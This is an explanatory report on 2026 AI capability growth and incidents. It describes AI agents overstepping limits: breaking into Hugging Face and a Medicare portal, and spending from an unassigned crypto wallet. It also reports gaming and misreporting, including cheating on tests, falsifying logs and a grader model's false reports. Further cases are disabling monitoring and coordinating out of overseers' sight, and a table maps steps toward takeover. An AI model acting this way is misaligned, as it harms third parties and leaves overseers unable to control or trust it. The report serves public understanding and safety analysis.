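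Ideas also get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues write that steady progress has required more and more research in industries from farming to semiconductors. AI might postpone this problem in some parts of AI research but not others. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take 50 hours, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 hours to 55. Making it infinitely fast cuts the total to 50, and then progress stops until someone improves the other process.

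Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt," which would look like the start of an explosion while it lasted. Their worry fits one of Anthropic's most impressive results. The company regularly asks Claude to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup. But there is a limit to how much code can be sped up, since code that already uses half of a chip's full speed can at most become twice as fast.

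### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point improvement in AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index must increase research effort by about 15%. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, so each doubling of efficiency has required a doubling of effort. A doubling of efficiency is worth about 4.5 points on the index, so a 4.5-point improvement must double research effort.

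Cunningham and colleagues then compared this with AI's effect so far. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. If researchers have since become four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff reported, their productivity has risen about 9% per point. They think the staff's figure is very likely too high, so the true gain is probably lower still. They conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be getting stronger.

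The 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful, so the latest figure could be much higher. As a made-up example, if productivity rose by only 10% in total over the first eight points and then climbed to four times its starting level over the last eight, it would have risen by an average of more than 17% per point in that second stretch. However, the survey asked about researchers' own output, and research effort also includes experiment compute, which AI does not multiply in the same way.

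The estimate also leaves out improvements in research judgment. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their three-month trend to the calculation, the loop became self-sustaining under most of the settings that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, if AI ran the whole laboratory. If a third of research spending still went to people, the loop became self-sustaining only under favorable assumptions. Adding the same trend to the AI Futures Project's model moved the median date for superintelligence from mid-2030 to late 2028. Jaffe and Sherburn call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. Both extrapolations rely on the assumption that a trend measured on single chips and small problems also holds for the largest experiments at the leading companies.

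Economists who study growth regard fading as the normal outcome of a feedback loop. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* treats the question as whether self-improvement can outweigh diminishing returns, which have prevailed in every industry so far. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI investment could outgrow what the economy can pay for, and that models may run short of good data. However, in a July note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill wrote that the evidence for any one of these reasons to expect fading was not overwhelming and that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities."

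Lorica reports that METR's later study of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is more direct evidence than any of the models provide, because METR could look at how the company's research works. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR ruled out a shortage of compute for experiments or saw no sign of one yet.

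A self-sustaining loop would need to improve only the abilities that advance AI research, many of which involve work that a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration of this kind more likely in the near term than a broad one. AI could then improve quickly at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at work that is hard to score, unless the faster research also led to a way for models to learn that work from less experience.

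## Has greater capability produced greater danger?

Danger depends on access and safeguards as well as capability, so the answer differs by type of danger. In the best-documented cases from 2026, AI agents did things nobody had asked them to do.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It meant each agent to work alone, without internet access. At first the public knew of only one or two agents that had broken into Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). But METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorized, sending more than 70,000 messages and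 files in less than a week. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

METR looked for the agents' motives in their working notes, which may be incomplete. Some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out the expected answers, but they carried on because they had concluded that the scoring program would also check how they got those answers. It didn't, so the attack gained them nothing. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the program worked.

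This motive is less sinister than a wish to harm Hugging Face, but the way the agents pursued it is alarming. Some wrote that the attack was outside their task and then joined it. One held back until another agent posted "GO," which it treated as permission. Others risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, or dropped those tasks to collect access that might be useful later. Safety researchers have long predicted this last behavior, because access to more computers helps with almost any goal. The agents also worked on ways to falsify records of their actions, and METR found false entries in about 7% of the records it checked.

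There is also evidence against the most alarming interpretation. The false entries were small tests that were easy to notice. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans." Some agents called the attack unethical and refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data. The attackers obtained only limited private data from Hugging Face. They were trying to fool a scoring program rather than people, but this is only slightly reassuring because a person investigating later would read the same records.

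METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long records to analyze and gave much of that work to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They looked almost entirely at July 7 to 13. Agents gained full control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers between July 13 and 19, but METR did not investigate that part of the incident.

### Medicare and OpenAI's other published cases

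The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, so their attack is not very surprising. An earlier incident in Australia is harder to explain this way. On June 19, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one government health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

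The known damage was slight. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said nobody believed it had accessed personal information "at this stage." However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reported that the incident might also have affected three other government systems.

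The delay in reporting the breach is more worrying than the data involved. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by August 12, nearly eight weeks after it happened. On September 10 the company emailed an inbox that the Australian government keeps for security tips from the public, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. The country's leaders therefore couldn't do anything about it until three months after it happened. A quiet theft could have continued for all of that time, although someone would have noticed a wrecked database much sooner.

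*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16. In one, an agent found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned." In another, a model assigned to grade other models tried to submit false reports about its findings.

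Nineteen cases are very few compared with the "billions" of runs that OpenAI reviewed, about one per 100 million runs if there were two billion. But even a very low rate can produce regular incidents when a company runs agents billions of times. A single case can also involve hundreds of agents, and the count includes only what OpenAI found and published. California's attorney general alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

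It is too early to say whether OpenAI has since fixed the problem. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, but similar cases from the autumn could still be undiscovered. OpenAI did not learn of three of the four cases it published in mid-October, all from June, until August or September.

Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents in the summer. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and tried to hide what it was doing. The list shows that the behavior is real and widespread, but not whether the rate per agent is rising, because people are using more agents and looking harder for misbehavior.

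The public also cannot count on hearing about the next case. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws the United States has passed so far would not cover events like these.

### Failing control or negligence?

Some people see these incidents as evidence that AI is getting beyond human control, while others blame careless companies. California takes the second view in a lawsuit it filed on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta says the July attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

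Much of the evidence for negligence comes from OpenAI itself. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company acknowledges that it ran the tests without many of the safeguards it uses for its public products. It already had software that monitors agents' reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand its significance. The test was also badly designed. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

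The same account also contains evidence that control is failing. OpenAI had tested the barrier around the agents, but the agents got through it by combining unknown flaws. Nobody at the company decided to train agents to cheat, but elaborate cheating became more common during one model's training, which reinforced it because it sometimes earned high scores. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Diligence in installing safeguards is not enough if agents can switch them off.

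OpenAI later found that its usual precautions, the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT, could have reduced the model's tendency to break into other systems during the test more than 100-fold. This supports the negligence explanation. But if 1% of 50,000 agents would break into something without precautions (these numbers are invented), a 100-fold reduction would still leave five agents out of 500. Even five could matter, because in July a single agent started the main message board that about 1,200 eventually used.

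The two explanations are compatible. If OpenAI had run the chatbots of 2023 in the same poorly guarded environment, little would have happened, because they were not capable enough to escape. The same carelessness had worse consequences with more capable models. The incidents are therefore evidence that capability has increased danger, even if every one of them was avoidable.

Future incidents will help show which explanation matters more. OpenAI says it now monitors all training and testing of this kind and no longer lets models use the live internet during these runs. If negligence was the main cause, serious incidents should become rare at companies that take such precautions. If they continue there, the deeper problem is controlling the models. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at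 least review the investigations. Without that, the public will have trouble telling whether incidents have become rarer or companies are disclosing fewer of them.

### Cyberattacks by people

Criminals and governments can also use AI to attack computers. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

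However, recorded flaws are only those that somebody has found and reported, and most of them already existed. Some defenders are also fixing far more flaws than they used to. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the recorded flaws, roughly the same share as in earlier years, so the new discoveries have not been unusually useful to them. But more flaws have been recorded, so the number exploited has roughly doubled on these figures. At 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of 100,000 flaws, compared with fewer than 700 at the same rate in 2025.

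A doubling in exploited flaws does not mean the damage has doubled, because one flaw in widely used software can cause more harm than a hundred in obscure programs. The count leaves out how many victims each flaw had and any attacks that nobody has noticed yet. We also can't tell from it how many of the attackers used AI, or whether they would have found other flaws without it.

Elsewhere, fixing flaws remains slower than finding them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) gives figures from VulnCheck's review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by its AI. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, which puts the fixed share at about 4%. Maintainers may need more time to address some of the recent reports.

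Between November 11 and 17, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people wondered whether a large AI attack had begun. The government and the companies found no evidence that a cyberattack caused the outages or that they were connected, according to another Associated Press report, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026), so they should not count as examples of AI attacks.

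AI may have contributed indirectly to the National Security Agency's outage, which the US director of national intelligence attributed to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. A hurried repair can break a working system, so organizations now have to choose between leaving a flaw unrepaired for longer and installing a fix they have not fully tested.

### Persuasion

AI has become very good at changing people's minds when they agree to talk to it. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations are especially strong evidence because people gave real money, whereas survey respondents may report a changed opinion just to be polite.

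Covert persuasion, which many people worry about more than open persuasion, had much less effect in one experiment. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a study of 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of a certain economic policy whenever it came up in conversation. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved opinions by 21 points.

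The small covert effect counts against the fear that a company could quietly change its users' politics. The effect may have been small because the policy did not come up often enough in ordinary use, or because people pay less attention to an argument when they are trying to do something else. A company that steered every conversation toward politics might have a larger effect, but its users would also be more likely to notice.

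The effect of either kind of persuasion on an election depends on how many people it reaches. To illustrate with invented shares of voters, suppose 2% have an openly persuasive conversation and each moves by 21 points, while half use a covertly biased assistant and each moves by one point. The open campaign shifts average opinion by 0.42 points (0.02 × 21) and the covert one by 0.5 points (0.5 × 1). Either of these tiny shifts could decide a very close vote.

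These calculations assume that the effects last until election day and that nobody argues back. In a real campaign, both sides would have access to similar AI, and much of their influence might cancel out. A government that controlled the only chatbots its citizens could use would face no such opposition. The experiments measured AI's effect on opinions, but the danger depends heavily on who controls the AI and whether people can hear the other side.

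### Biological weapons

No comparable record of incidents exists for biological weapons. No publicly known mass-casualty biological attack has been carried out with AI's help, so the evidence comes from tests of what information models can provide and how much they help people.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by more than 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, notes that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI with its ChatGPT agent in July. The report also stresses that it is uncertain whether good results on knowledge tests translate into greater risk in practice, where an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill.

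Readers can easily mistake a company's statement that it "could not rule out" a danger for a finding that the danger exists. A company that cannot show its model is safe has good reason to add safeguards, because the possible harm is so large. But the safeguards are evidence of the company's caution and do not establish that the model would have helped anyone cause that harm.

A better test gives people real laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either AI and the internet or the internet alone. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group. That is a difference of about one person, four against five, so the experiment gives no sign that AI helped novices complete the whole series.

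The study can't rule out a substantial benefit either. So few people finished that even a doubling of the success rate would have been hard to detect. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The models also date from mid-2025, and AI has become much more capable since.

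A modest amount of help makes little difference to someone who has little chance of success. It could matter more to a trained person who lacks only one or two skills, but an experiment on novices does not measure that. Safeguards add another uncertainty, since they may be stopping people whose attempts would have shown how dangerous the models are.

### A shelved model and worried employees

In September OpenAI canceled the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), it was worse than the previous model in two ways that matter for control: it was less honest about what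 it had and had not done, and it more often went ahead without asking the user's permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

The improvement and the decline may be connected. If a training program awards points only for finished tasks, an agent that stops to ask for permission on one task in ten, and gets no answer, can finish at most 90% of them. An agent that never asks can finish them all, so the training will favor it. OpenAI has not said that this happened, but it is one way that making agents more capable could make them less safe unless developers also reward them for stopping.

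The case also shows that safeguards can work. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before the public had the model, and gave up a valuable release. Mowshowitz has noted that OpenAI still released a later model in the series, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Future tests may be less reliable. Fortune reports that when OpenAI evaluated GPT-6 Astra, it found that the model's written reasoning had become substantially less useful for detecting misbehavior. Bonta's lawsuit also cites OpenAI research from the autumn that found models harder to supervise as they become more capable. This is some of the most direct evidence that AI's capability is growing faster than companies' ability to control it, because it concerns the tools they use to detect other problems.

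In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reports that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. These models have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources, who described a dangerously fast-growing gap between AI's power and people's control over it. Some employees think researchers can fix this, while others want training to stop.

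These people have seen models that outsiders cannot test, so their opinion deserves attention. But two dozen sources at companies with thousands of employees are not a representative sample, and worried employees have more reason to speak to a journalist than others do. Their claims will be hard to evaluate until the companies publish what happened in the internal tests.

Some staff have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe, and the summer's incidents support this. OpenAI had not released the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was also internal. Internal models may run with weaker safeguards than public ones, as they did in both cases. Withholding a model keeps it from criminals who could use it for cyberattacks or weapons, but it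 does much less to stop the model's own agents from causing trouble.

### Catastrophes without a past record

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, but that is very weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were the same every year. Even an annual risk of 53% would leave a 5% chance of four years without a catastrophe (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05), so a record this short can exclude only enormous risks. The actual evidence is weaker still, because the models of 2026 are much more capable than those of 2023, and years without a catastrophe from weak models reveal little about strong ones. For extinction, the record is useless, because anyone alive to look at it will find that extinction has not happened yet.

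Smaller incidents are more informative, because they can reveal which steps toward a catastrophe AI systems have already taken. For agents to take control away from people permanently, several things would probably have to happen:

| Step | Evidence from the 2026 cases |
|---|---|
| Agents act against instructions | Yes, at several companies |
| They get out of an isolated environment | Yes, in July |
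| They cooperate in large numbers | Yes, about 700 in one attack |
| They hide their actions from people | Rarely; most of the tampering in July was aimed at a scoring program |
| They keep going when people try to stop them | In part; agents found new routes after OpenAI closed earlier ones, but these cases do not show agents surviving a shutdown |
| They cause harm that people cannot reverse | No |

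The last steps could be far harder than the first. Hiding from an automated scorer for a few days is much easier than hiding from a whole company for months, and the agents in July often got in each other's way. This fits METR's view that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But all the steps marked "yes" happened within a few months, with models that are already out of date.

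Aviation authorities can use near misses to estimate how likely a crash is because there have also been real crashes, so they know roughly how often a certain kind of near miss turns into one. Nobody knows the equivalent rate for AI. Two people can therefore agree on the details of the Hugging Face attack while one sees an embarrassing accident and the other sees most of the steps needed for a disaster. Estimates such as Evan Hubinger's 10% chance of extinction have to rest on judgments about the remaining steps, because they can't be calculated from the cases so far.
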